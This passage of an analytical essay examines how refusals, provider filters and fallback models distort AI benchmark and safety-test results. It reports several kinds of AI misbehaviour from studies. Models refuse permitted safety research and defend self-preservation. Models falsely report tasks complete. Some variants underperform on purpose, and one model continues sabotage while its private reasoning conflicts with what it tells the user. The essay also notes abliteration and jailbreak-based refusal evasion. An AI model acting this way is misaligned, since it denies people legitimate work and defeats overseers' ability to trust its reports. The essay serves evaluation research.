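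GPT-5.5 passed only one more task than Fable 5 among those that Fable 5 did alone. GPT-5.5 also did about as well on those tasks as on the whole set (23.8 and 24.0 per cent), so Anthropic's filter doesn't seem to have selected tasks that were unusually hard or easy for a comparable model. That is some reason to think the selection effect on Fable 5's score of 22.8 per cent was small. The pass rate on the diverted tasks was 17.6 per cent, close to the 15.8 per cent that Opus 4.8 scored on the test by itself.

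### Whether the blocked tasks were harder

Other models' results can also help interpret a score on a question-and-answer test. Fable 5 refused 222 of the 1,273 questions in MedQA, which come from American medical licensing examinations. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* reports that the model scored 79.7 per cent when refusals were counted as failures and 96.6 per cent when they were excluded. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 scored between 94.3 and 96.0 per cent and refused almost no questions.

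The study concludes that Fable 5 matches or exceeds the other models wherever it answers. But it compares Fable 5's accuracy on only the questions it answered with the other models' accuracy on nearly all of them. The study also reports that all three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions Fable 5 missed (222 refusals and 36 wrong answers). Even if those 215 include all 36 wrong answers, at least 179 of the refused questions were ones that every other model got right. If Fable 5 could have answered those correctly too, it would have scored between 93.8 and 97.2 per cent. Its raw score is therefore a poor guide to its medical knowledge, but it remains unclear whether it knew more than GPT-5.

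*DISCERN* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can work like scientists, was stricter and gave Fable 5 no overall score of its own. It estimated the difficulty of each task from the results of eight other models. The average was 0.262 for the tasks Fable 5 answered and 0.309 for those it refused, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.47). *DISCERN* rightly does not treat this as proof that the refusals were random, since Fable 5 refused every task in 12 of the 32 task families and none in another 16.

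*DISCERN* calculated a figure for the combined system by inserting Opus outputs where Fable 5 had refused. A controlled comparison suggests that this kind of reconstruction can work for short questions. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) tested Fable 5 alone, Opus 4.8 alone, and Fable 5 with the fallback on the same prompts. Filling the gaps in Fable 5's solo run with Opus 4.8's answers predicted a score of 0.91, and the real fallback run scored 0.92.

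Ozelim and Zenil also found that prompts far from any obvious danger can be blocked. In the induction part of their test, a model sees the inputs and outputs of a short hidden program, all written in zeros and ones, and predicts the output for a new input. Claude Opus 5 refused every such query. Ozelim and Zenil also found prompts that both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 refused, so even a run with the fallback on can have missing answers.

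### Blocks partway through a task

Some flagged prompts reached Fable 5, although *Claude's Benchmark Problems* states that none did. In the biomedical study, 39 of the 305 refusals on one test came with substantial clinical reasoning, so the model had already begun to answer when the filter stopped it.

On longer tasks, most blocks can come after the model has started working. LatchBio, which makes software for biological data, ran Fable 5.1 through 10,552 attempts at its benchmarks. On the biosecurity tests, most refusals came almost immediately, which suggests a filter on the input. On the other tests, most came after the analysis had started. In the median case among these later refusals, the model had written about 1,900 tokens (pieces of text) and run four commands before the filter stopped it. Two fifths of these attempts had opened an .h5ad data file, so the data, rather than the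 instructions, may have triggered the filter.

Late blocks penalise long tasks in particular. If each step of a task has an independent chance h of triggering a filter, a task of n steps escapes with probability

(1 − h)ⁿ.

If each step had an independent 1 per cent chance of being blocked, 61 per cent of 50-step tasks would finish without a block, but only 13 per cent of 200-step tasks would. Real steps are not independent, since a model may keep returning to the same sensitive file. The trend still agrees with LatchBio's results, in which Fable 5.1 refused all the long-horizon tasks. A benchmark that found a model's success falling as tasks grew longer could be measuring the filter as much as the model's ability to complete long tasks.

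A late switch also makes the result harder to attribute. The fallback model may start from a sound plan and half-finished code, or from flawed work. Scoring the task as a failure for Fable ignores whatever it did before the switch, while scoring it as a success gives Fable credit for what the fallback model did.

The unit in which testers report fallback matters for the same reason. For Fable 5, Anthropic expected fallback in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and Artificial Analysis found it in about 8 per cent of tasks. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback models produced about 4 per cent of the output tokens. These figures don't show that fallback halved between the two models, because a short science question uses few tokens and a long coding task many, so fallback that mostly handles short questions looks smaller when measured in tokens.

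### Different scores under one name

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after its launch and restored public access on July 1. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the two releases on benchmarks Mercor runs. The main change was a new cyber security classifier, which flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests and sent them to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, fell by about 10 points to 54.8 per cent.

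Nearly all of the loss came from the observability half of the test, which involves finding faults from the records of running software. Scores there fell from 69.67 to 50.33 per cent, while scores on integration tasks fell from 61.33 to 59.33 per cent. On APEX-Agents, which covers professional services, the model solved 243 of 480 tasks, compared with 246 before. Mercor says the new release seems to struggle with diagnosis, but it also attributes the drop to the classifier. If the classifier caused the drop, the scores give no reason to think the model became worse at diagnosis. A count of the diverted tasks in each half would test this explanation.

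The filter can also produce an apparent improvement. In the GlobeBench results of Saban and colleagues, who used no fallback, Fable 5 declined 80 per cent of the items and Fable 5.1 declined 41 per cent. On the items each answered, their scores were almost identical, at 36.84 and 36.62 per cent. Counting declined items as failures gives about 7 per cent for Fable 5 and 22 per cent for Fable 5.1. The newer product solved about three times as many items, entirely because it answered more of them. The two accuracies cover different items, so they don't prove that the underlying ability stayed the same, but a reader who saw only the scores of 7 and 22 per cent would probably assume a large advance.

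The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and passes back the results, also changes the refusal rate. On one of LatchBio's benchmarks, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3 per cent of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8 per cent in Claude Code. Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity, so there is no simple correction for the harness's effect. LatchBio chose not to quantify the improvement from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1, which had answered only 7 of 100 tasks on one benchmark.

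### The limits that users could not see

Anthropic had a different policy, since reversed, for requests involving frontier AI development. When Fable 5 detected such work, it still answered, but with interventions that made it less effective and without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic disclosed this policy in a single paragraph of the system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

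An evaluator can't easily tell a weakened answer from a failed one. Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 tasks on building the systems that train large models. If a filter had openly blocked 20 of the others, the forced-attempt score would lie between 40 and 60 per cent. If the weakening is hidden, it might have caused any of the 60 failures, so the range is 40 to 100 per cent. Repeating the test wouldn't narrow the range, because the same requests would presumably trigger the same limits.

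The 0.03 per cent estimate does not rule out a large effect on a particular benchmark, because it is an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with training AI models. Fable 5's visible safeguards also affected only a small share of sessions on average, yet Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100 per cent of questions on biology and cyber security. A benchmark focused on training AI models could have been affected just as heavily, and evaluators could not have detected this from the logs.

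Anthropic said it limited this work because Fable 5 could speed up other developers of powerful AI whose safeguards might be weaker than Anthropic's. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a ban is least likely to stop developers who are willing to break it. Anthropic could also defend keeping the limits secret, because people trying to get around a filter can learn from visible blocks which attempts have failed. But that argument applies at least as strongly to biology and cyber security, where Anthropic had chosen visible blocks.

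Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert loss of access "appalling", and the policy analyst Dean Ball called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would keep the full model for its own frontier research while weakening it for everyone else's. The day after the release, Anthropic told Goldman it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. According to the system card's changelog for June 11, these requests now trigger a visible fallback to an Opus model.

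Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives with the visible version. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, argues that a visible switch would still be less disruptive than a rare hidden limit, even if it happened ten times as often. With a visible switch, the worst outcome is an answer from Opus 4.8, whereas a hidden limit makes everyone who works on machine learning suspicious of every odd result. The argument is even stronger for measurement. An evaluator can count visible switches and calculate bounds on their effect on the score, but when a hidden limit's reach is unknown, even the results it didn't affect are in doubt.

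In September Vals AI tested Fable 5.1 on its RSI Index, a set of five tasks in which a model does language-model research and development on its own. Fable 5.1 came first with 35.03 per cent, ahead of Opus 5 with 32.10 per cent. If the hidden limits had still been in force, nobody outside Anthropic could have known whether that score was close to what the model could do.

### A score for the model or for the product

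Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, make the case for scoring the product as deployed. They tested twelve coding agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1 under security restrictions like those in large organisations. They left Fable 5's fallback on because an organisation would deploy it that way, and fallback occurred in 27.6 per cent of the 801 Fable 5 trials. This is the right test for a company choosing a coding agent, because the company needs to know whether the work gets done and has little reason to care which of Anthropic's models did it.

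A product score must still specify the product. Users of Anthropic's apps get the fallback automatically, but programmers using the API get a refusal unless the fallback is on. On GPQA Diamond, app users would have received something like the 93 per cent performance, and API users without the fallback something like the 56 per cent. Both figures therefore measure delivered performance for different ways of using Fable 5, not the model itself.

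Someone tracking the progress of AI needs the model's own score, because a product's score can change, or stay the same, for reasons unrelated to the model. If a filter blocks every task, the product gets the same score as its fallback model. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows Fable 5 falling back on 100 per cent of one benchmark, ProgramBench. Replacing the fallback can also raise the score. Vals AI's tests of Fable 5 used Opus 4.8 as the fallback, while its tests of Fable 5.1 used both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so part of any difference between the two blended scores may come from the newer Opus.

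Anthropic could measure both. Its system card uses Mythos 5, without the safeguards, to measure underlying capability and Fable 5 to measure what ordinary users experience, and it states which model each evaluation tested. Outside testers had no public access to Mythos 5. The Batch's article objects that a score without the classifiers would describe a model the public can't use, and that a score with them can become outdated because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time. Both points are correct and are reasons to label and date each score, but they don't make either kind useless.

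For outsiders, Vals AI's treatment of Fable 5.1 seems the best of the published approaches. It reports the score with the fallback model, the score without it, and the number of tasks on which the fallback assisted. From these, readers can calculate the success rate on unassisted tasks and the bounds on the model's own score. A single score that blends in the fallback's results, or one that counts refusals as failures, leaves out information the tester already had.

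### The newest models

Few published results for the latest models are that detailed. *SayDo* (2026), a November test of how safely models control robots, counts answers blocked by a provider's filter as refusals. The filter blocked Claude Fable 5.2's first answer in 32 single-turn episodes, many of them in a laboratory task where the plan would have mixed bleach with hydrochloric acid. The filter also ended at least one of the model's turns in 42 of 340 longer laboratory episodes, in which the model repeatedly received results and chose its next action.

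OpenAI's models are subject to filters too. In *SayDo*, the provider's filter blocked the first answers of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in five episodes each. Davidovich and colleagues had earlier found that OpenAI's servers sometimes refused one attempt and accepted an identical one, so a single run may misstate the refusal rate. Comparable figures on refusals and fallback don't seem to be public for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra or for Gemini 4.

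The current leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam is less detailed than the June results for Fable 5 were. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 45.9 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 joint second with 43.4 and GPT-6 Astra next with 42.6. It reports running time and output tokens but not refusals or fallback. Of the 122 tasks, 31 come from health, medicine and the life sciences, where Anthropic's filters have been most active. Carbon leads Opus 5.5 by three tasks, so a few blocked tasks could have decided the order.

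Snorkel AI's site also lists results for Terminal-Bench-Science, which uses scientists' own workflows. Fable 5.1 scored 40.0 per cent and Opus 5.5 scored 63.3 per cent, but the two models were less than 2 points apart on a test of designing software libraries. Fable 5.1 may be worse at scientific work, but LatchBio's experience makes blocked requests at least as likely an explanation for the 23-point gap. Which explanation is correct can't be determined from the listed scores.

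## Refusals in tests for danger and for safe conduct

A model that scores zero on a test for dangerous abilities because it refused to answer looks safer than it is, as model B did on the pathogen questions. This is usually a worse mistake than underrating a model on a science benchmark, because developers and governments use tests for dangerous abilities to decide how closely to guard a model. Refusals also affect tests of conduct, in which evaluators give a model a chance to misbehave and see whether it does. If the model declines the task, they don't learn how it would have behaved while doing it.

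### Zeros that look like safety

In a dangerous-capability test, evaluators set tasks such as breaking into a computer system or troubleshooting work with a pathogen, and treat success as a warning. Developers train models to refuse many of the same tasks. The full-set score gives the lowest estimate of ability on any test, so on these tests it is the most reassuring score.

*Cybench* (2024), a benchmark of hacking-competition tasks, provides an early example. Only Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused tasks on ethical grounds. Claude 3 Opus did some of the work on a task called Unbreakable but stopped just before writing the exploit. It attempted two other tasks, Frog WAF and Delulu, without objecting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused a task called Dynastic in two of the test's setups, objecting to running commands in one and to explaining decryption in the other. *Cybench* lists the refusals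 task by task, so readers can tell which zero scores came from refusals and not from failed attempts.

A refusal may also be easy to get past. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) draws on an argument by Qi and colleagues that safety training often affects only the first few words of a reply and leaves the hazardous ability intact. If that is right, a user who gets the model past those opening words may get the rest of the answer. The paper proposes checking inside the network whether features related to the hazard stay active while the model refuses. It has so far applied the full analysis to only two small Gemma models, so it doesn't yet show how deep refusals go in leading models.

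### Helpful-only variants

Developers can avoid most refusals by testing a helpful-only variant, a version of the model trained or configured to refuse little or nothing. They may make one by leaving out much of the safety training, or by fine-tuning the finished model on examples of complying with harmful requests. With an open model, anyone can also try "abliteration", finding the direction in the network's internal activity that goes with refusing and removing it from the weights.

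Switching off a filter is a smaller change. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model as Claude Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards, so it keeps whatever reluctance Anthropic trained into the weights. "Without safeguards" can therefore describe a test of a model that can still refuse or of one that can't. In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic says that the model "operating without safeguards" was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most cyber security tests. That wording alone doesn't show whether the tested version could still refuse.

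Anthropic's influence-operation test shows why the model variant matters. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the original design. The model gets tools for a simulated social media platform and has to run a whole campaign while moderators and opponents push back. One of the two scenarios is a voter-suppression campaign that uses fake grassroots accounts. Anthropic used a helpful-only model because it wanted to measure raw capability, not the strength of the safeguards.

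Anthropic reported results from an updated version of the test for both forms of Claude Opus 5, which was released in July 2026. The helpful-only version remained well below the capability needed to run an operation autonomously, and the fully trained version kept refusing. These were two separate obstacles to misuse, because the model would still have lacked the skill if someone had found a way around the refusals.

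In the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the helpful-only variant was more capable on this test than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. Testing the refusing models would probably not have revealed the improvement over Opus 5, because a model that refuses the whole campaign scores zero however capable it is.

### Reporting results with and without safeguards

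Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should publish results from tests run both before and after safeguards are added. The earlier tests show how much harm would be possible if someone jailbroke the model, fine-tuned it or stole its weights, and the later ones show whether the safeguards work. They found that most companies at the time reported only one of the two.

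They tested the idea on four models. Since they had no access to versions without safeguards, they measured knowledge with WMDP-Chem, a set of chemistry questions related to weapons but mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to build a chemical weapon and counted how often each model complied. GPT-4o and o1 answered 70 to 75 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly, against 55 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and the other three models each complied with fewer than 15 per cent.

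A rough calculation, assuming that compliance and knowledge were unrelated, suggests that GPT-4o would have given correct help on a little over a third of the dangerous requests, o1 on at most about 11 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on at most about 8 per cent. On these figures, o1 and Claude look similar. Without refusals, however, o1 would have risen to more than 70 per cent and Claude to 55. The safeguards were preventing more correct help from o1 than from Claude, so a leak of o1's weights would have mattered more.

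Bowen and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and their thresholds for sorting the models (60 per cent for knowledge and 20 per cent for compliance) are arbitrary. Mild questions are also an imperfect substitute for a helpful-only variant, because they test whether a model knows relevant facts but not whether it could guide someone through weeks of laboratory work.

System cards in 2026 go further, though not uniformly. OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had both reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber security capabilities, and described the safeguards separately. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on that card, notes that OpenAI also adjusted the refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after the models became easier to jailbreak. Results with safeguards on therefore need a date, as Fable 5's benchmark scores did.

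### Is the variant the same model?

One objection to helpful-only testing is that nobody will use the variant being tested. Its developer trained it differently, which could change more than its willingness to answer.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI used for internal evaluations, sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. The paper attributes this to the helpful-only training, which had probably generalised into mild misalignment, meaning that the model pursued or expressed aims its developers did not want. Further fine-tuning on harmless human-written data made this particular behaviour worse.

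Similar problems occur in other variants. A helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes wished for fewer restrictions, supposedly to help users better. Several variants endorsed users' delusions, and most kept helping with harmful requests even when the system prompt told them to refuse. Training to comply seems to be the cause, since fine-tuning on a similar amount of harmless data had no such effect in controlled comparisons. Researchers have reduced most of these problems by also training the variant to have a consistent character, though endorsing delusions was harder to remove.

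This objection nearly rules out using helpful-only variants to test conduct. Whether a variant lies, seeks power or behaves well, its conduct is poor evidence of how the released model would behave. The objection is weaker for capability tests, because it seems unlikely that training a model to comply with requests would by itself teach it to plan a cyber attack. If the variant succeeds, the released model very probably has the ability too, or could acquire it with little effort.

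A failure by a helpful-only variant is harder to interpret, because the extra training may have damaged its skills and it may still be declining tasks. Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, often refuses harmful requests. In a simple arithmetic test, the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 also underperformed on purpose much more often than the ordinary version when both had a goal that a high score would obstruct. So an evaluator who switches to a helpful-only variant to avoid refusals could end up with gaps in the results that are harder to notice.

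Developers can at least look for these gaps. In one check, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, some from a helpful-only snapshot, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade each one for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. This should catch open refusals fairly well, but it is less likely to catch a model that holds back without saying so, since the grader sees only the transcript.

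### Refusal rate as a safety score

In the tests described so far, refusals get in the way of measurement. Other tests measure refusals themselves and count a high refusal rate on harmful requests as a sign of safety. That rate alone is a bad measure, because a model that refused every request would get full marks. The evaluator also needs to include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, to check whether the model refuses those too.

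XSTest, an early and widely used test of this kind, pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe ones. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* entry gives results for 81 models on the 450 prompts and marks the test as saturated, meaning the test no longer separates the best models well. Newer tests cover specialised fields, where harmless and harmful requests are harder to tell apart.

In May 2026 Weidener and colleagues published *RefusalBench*, a test of biological research prompts that is unrelated to the 2025 test of the same name mentioned earlier. It has 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in a set ask for the same kind of work, such as designing a protein that binds to a target, but each has a different target. In the benign version, the target is an ordinary human protein. In the borderline version, it comes from a dangerous pathogen, and in the dual-use version, it is a toxin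 or comes from an organism under the strictest controls. Each of 19 models answered every prompt five times, and a panel of other models classified the replies.

Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6 per cent for Kimi K2.6, with Grok 4.20 at 46.3 per cent. The results look very different when split by type of request. Treating the overall rate as a measure of safety would make Kimi seem about twice as safe as Grok.

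| | Refused | Not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use request | Kimi 95.3%, Grok 81.7% | Kimi 4.7%, Grok 18.3% |
| Benign request | Kimi 91.5%, Grok 3.0% | Kimi 8.5%, Grok 97.0% |

Kimi refused nearly everything, and the danger of the request made almost no difference. Grok let through more of the dual-use requests but answered nearly all the benign ones. A test with only the top row would favour Kimi, and one with only the bottom row would favour Llama, which refused nothing there. Weidener and colleagues combine the rows with a statistic called Youden's J:

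J = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests.

J is 1 for a model that separates the two perfectly and 0 for one that refuses everything or nothing. The table below gives J for seven of the models. The last column comes from a separate set of 15 requests that asked openly for harmful results and had no legitimate purpose.

| Model | Overall refusals | Benign | Dual-use | J | Openly harmful |
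|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 1.3% |

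The two Claude models show how a rising refusal rate can mislead. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request, so Opus 4.7 could not refuse more of them. Opus 4.7's overall refusal rate was still 16 points higher, mainly because it refused more than twice as many benign requests, but also more borderline ones.

A weakness of J is that it depends on which requests the evaluator counts as harmful. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused few dual-use requests but nearly all the openly harmful ones, so its J rises from 0.13 to 0.92 if the evaluator uses the openly harmful requests instead of the dual-use ones. J also depends on how the evaluator classifies replies. Gemini partly answered 64.3 per cent of the dual-use requests, leaving out important parts or adding caveats. Counting those answers as refusals would raise its dual-use refusal rate from 17 to 81 per cent.

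The test setup can affect refusals just as much. When Weidener and colleagues tried other system prompts on a subset of the questions, refusal rates changed by 27 to 87 points for the three non-Anthropic models and by less than 7 points for Anthropic's two models.

### Hidden hazards and alarming words

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to AI agents that work with data files. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 "red-team" tasks with a concealed hazard. In one red-team task, a user wants help producing the protein in an attached file, and the agent can discover that it is a toxin only by inspecting the sequence. One routine task involves designing molecules that bind to a component of cobra venom, as antivenom researchers do.

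Wintermute and colleagues ran 16 combinations of model and harness three times on each task. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the red-team tasks. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the red-team tasks, so J would be negative for almost all of them. Across the combinations, the two rates had a correlation of 0.91. The researchers conclude that alarming words in the request, rather than the biology behind it, trigger most refusals.

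That reading is plausible, but the experts designed the test to bring out this weakness. The routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen", while the people who wrote the red-team tasks tried to avoid them. The results show that a careful attacker could get past these systems, but not that the systems refuse harmless work more often than harmful work in everyday use. The true refusal rates may also be a little higher than the published ones, because about a tenth of the 5,136 runs produced no usable record and the study counted them as not blocked.

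The two biology tests also apply different standards to similar requests. *BioSecBench-Refusal* classes designing a binder for cobra toxin as routine research, while *RefusalBench* classes designing a binder for a bacterial toxin as a dual-use request that a model should refuse. A model that refused all such work would therefore look overcautious on the first test and well judged on the second. Wintermute and colleagues accept that there is no single correct answer. They present the routine tasks as a measure of a system's strictness, which developers may reasonably set at different levels.

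Artificial Analysis avoids most of this dispute in its Safety Index, launched on December 1, 2026, by covering only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines four public tests with one of its own, which checks whether models still refuse when common jailbreaking techniques are used. The score is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals.

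The score depends heavily on the weight and the type of mean. With an ordinary average and a weight of 0.7 on refusing harmful requests, a model that refused everything would score 70, about the same as a model that refused 60 per cent of harmful requests and answered 95 per cent of harmless ones. A user choosing a model should look at the two rates separately, since a hospital would weigh them differently from the operator of a public chatbot. The narrow choice of harms is also a limitation, because the index leaves out dual-use requests for now, and developers disagree most about those.

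### Refusals by the model and blocks by the provider

A refusal rate usually describes a whole system, and two systems can have the same rate for different reasons. In Weidener and colleagues' study, 99.8 per cent of the refusals from Anthropic's models gave the same kind of reason, an appeal to safety policy. They take this as a sign that most of these refusals came from a filter with a few standard replies rather than from the models' case-by-case judgment. They therefore describe the large gap between Anthropic and other companies as an effect of using Anthropic's service, and don't claim to have measured the underlying models.

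Wintermute and colleagues could separate providers' blocks from the models' own refusals because the blocks leave recognisable messages in the logs. For most combinations, blocks far outnumbered refusals. GPT-5.5's provider blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4 per cent of the total. That 4 per cent understates how often the model refuses, because only 60 per cent of the tasks reached it, and it refused about 7 per cent of those. If every task had reached it, its refusal rate could have been anywhere from 4 to 44 per cent.

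Wintermute and colleagues suggest that models might do better than filters if they had room to reason. To test this, they asked the agents not to carry out each task but to judge whether it raised a biosecurity concern. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5 and 19.6 per cent of the red-team tasks, compared with 13 per cent when the agents simply received the request. But GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks rose from 4 to 20 per cent of the total. On these figures, extra scrutiny made the model refuse more tasks of both kinds, and it turned away more legitimate research than hidden hazards. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is small, because few requests reached the models.

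The distinction between a model and its filter matters most when someone can run the model without the filter, as a thief who stole its weights could. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the additional safeguards that it applies in production. The model helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests less often. Yet the public version declined 41 per cent of the items on GlobeBench, nearly all because of a cyber security filter. The same model can therefore appear unusually permissive or unusually strict, depending on whether the evaluator tests it with the filter.

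For the Safety Index, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open models without any safety classifier. This is a fair way to represent a determined attacker, who can download an open model and run it without protection but can't remove a classifier from someone else's server. However, a closed model's lead over an open one may come entirely from the classifier, so the lead is weak evidence that the closed model's developer trained it better.

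### Refusals in a test for sabotage

Companies increasingly use AI models to help with research on AI safety. A model that opposed the purpose of that research could damage it. *Investigating models for misalignment*, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gives examples such as weakening safety guardrails, slipping subtle bugs into oversight tools or poisoning the training data of later models. UK AISI has tested whether models do this when they get the chance.

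Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, and a second model simulated the user and the results of any commands. The researchers varied four things:

- the purpose of the research, which was either safety-related, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or general, such as improving its mathematics;
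- the activity, such as writing training data or choosing a monitoring system;
- whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one;
- whether the tested model worked alone or with a user.

The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. A grading model flagged a small share of the runs, but the researchers read a sample of these and judged every run in the sample a false alarm.

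Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview frequently refused the safety-related tasks but refused general research much less often. Opus 4.1 refused far less often than either, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. Overall refusal rates did not depend on whether the research would change the tested model itself. Letting the models reason before replying reduced refusals somewhat for the Opus 4.5 preview but had little effect on Sonnet 4.5. The preview sometimes considered refusing and then decided it was overthinking.

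The two models gave three main reasons for refusing. They objected to the aim of some of the research, arguing for instance that a model's self-preservation could be valid or that models should be free to report wrongdoing. They said an AI system should not take part in its own training without proper human approval. And they considered some tasks too broad or too consequential, because the work would directly affect models in public use. The second and third reasons are not obviously bad, and a company might want its models to raise them.

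These refusals happened outside the test too. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help the researchers format text that described their scenarios. Another time, it objected to editing transcripts so that models said they were in real use, and agreed only after a researcher wrote a file explaining why the work mattered. The Opus 4.5 preview refused even with the explanation.

### Counting a refusal when the evaluator can try again

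The refusal rate in this test depends on how one counts refusals. The simulating model could rewind a conversation and try another approach, and often did so after a refusal. If the tested model refuses at first and agrees on the second attempt, the refusal rate for that scenario is 0 based on the last attempt alone, 1 if any refusal counts, and 0.5 as an average over the attempts. Souly and colleagues therefore track the three figures separately.

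The simulating model also affected the results by sometimes turning harmless tasks into objectionable ones. It did this because it was instructed to find misalignment, and to persuade the tested model that the task was against its interests without provoking an outright refusal. It turned one task, about improving a model's mathematics, into giving students the answers to their homework, which the tested models sometimes refused. When the researchers removed these instructions, refusals of general research fell for Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for the Opus 4.5 preview.

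Models that worked alone could also avoid a task by using a tool to report it complete, and Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often did so without attempting the task. An evaluator who relied on these reports would have recorded refused tasks as finished and counted them as free of sabotage.

### What no sabotage in accepted tasks can show

Suppose a model accepts 60 of 100 tasks, refuses 40 and sabotages none. If the accepted tasks are a random sample of similar tasks, zero cases in 60 is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true sabotage rate of up to about 5 per cent on such tasks. The test provides no evidence of how the model would carry out the tasks it refused. If it had to carry out all 100, it might sabotage none of them or as many as 40.

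Those 40 refused tasks may be the ones on which sabotage is most likely, because a model that objects to research on reducing self-preservation has a motive to spoil it. One could also argue that a model willing to refuse openly has no need for sabotage. Both arguments are reasonable, and we can't tell from the accepted tasks which is right, because the model had no strong objection to most of them.

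In the tests where models worked alone, if the model stopped without finishing, the simulating model sent it repeated notices asking it to continue. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview occasionally gave in after two or three notices, having decided that the task was less harmful than they had thought. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage in these runs either. But a model that has changed its mind about a task no longer has the same motive to sabotage it, so these runs offer little evidence of whether it would sabotage the tasks it kept refusing.

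Newer models have made the problem smaller. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports on a larger set of 297 scenarios, in which models carried out whole tasks on their own. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 refused almost none of the safety research, so the results cover nearly every task in the test. The institute again found no spontaneous sabotage. If the scenarios were independent and typical of real work, this would imply a sabotage rate of no more than about 1 per cent. Refusals are still specific to the subject, since Opus 4.7 refused three quarters of the benign biology requests.

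A low refusal rate still leaves other doubts about the result. All the tested models could tell these scenarios from real use when asked to, so they may have behaved well because they recognised a test. UK AISI also tried a different method, in which each model took over a task after an earlier model had begun to sabotage it. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7. In 65 per cent of those cases, Mythos Preview's private reasoning conflicted with what it told the user. UK AISI cautions that models may never meet such a situation in practice, so the 7 per cent is not an estimate of how often Mythos Preview would sabotage research on its own. The result does show that a model with almost no refusals and no spontaneous sabotage can still behave badly in a situation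 the main test didn't include.

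## Underperforming without saying so

Sandbagging, or deliberate and undisclosed underperformance, can't be counted from the results because it looks like an ordinary failed attempt. Open refusals and task choices are easier to study. UK AISI could count the research tasks that its tested models refused, and an evaluator can log which tasks a model openly picks.

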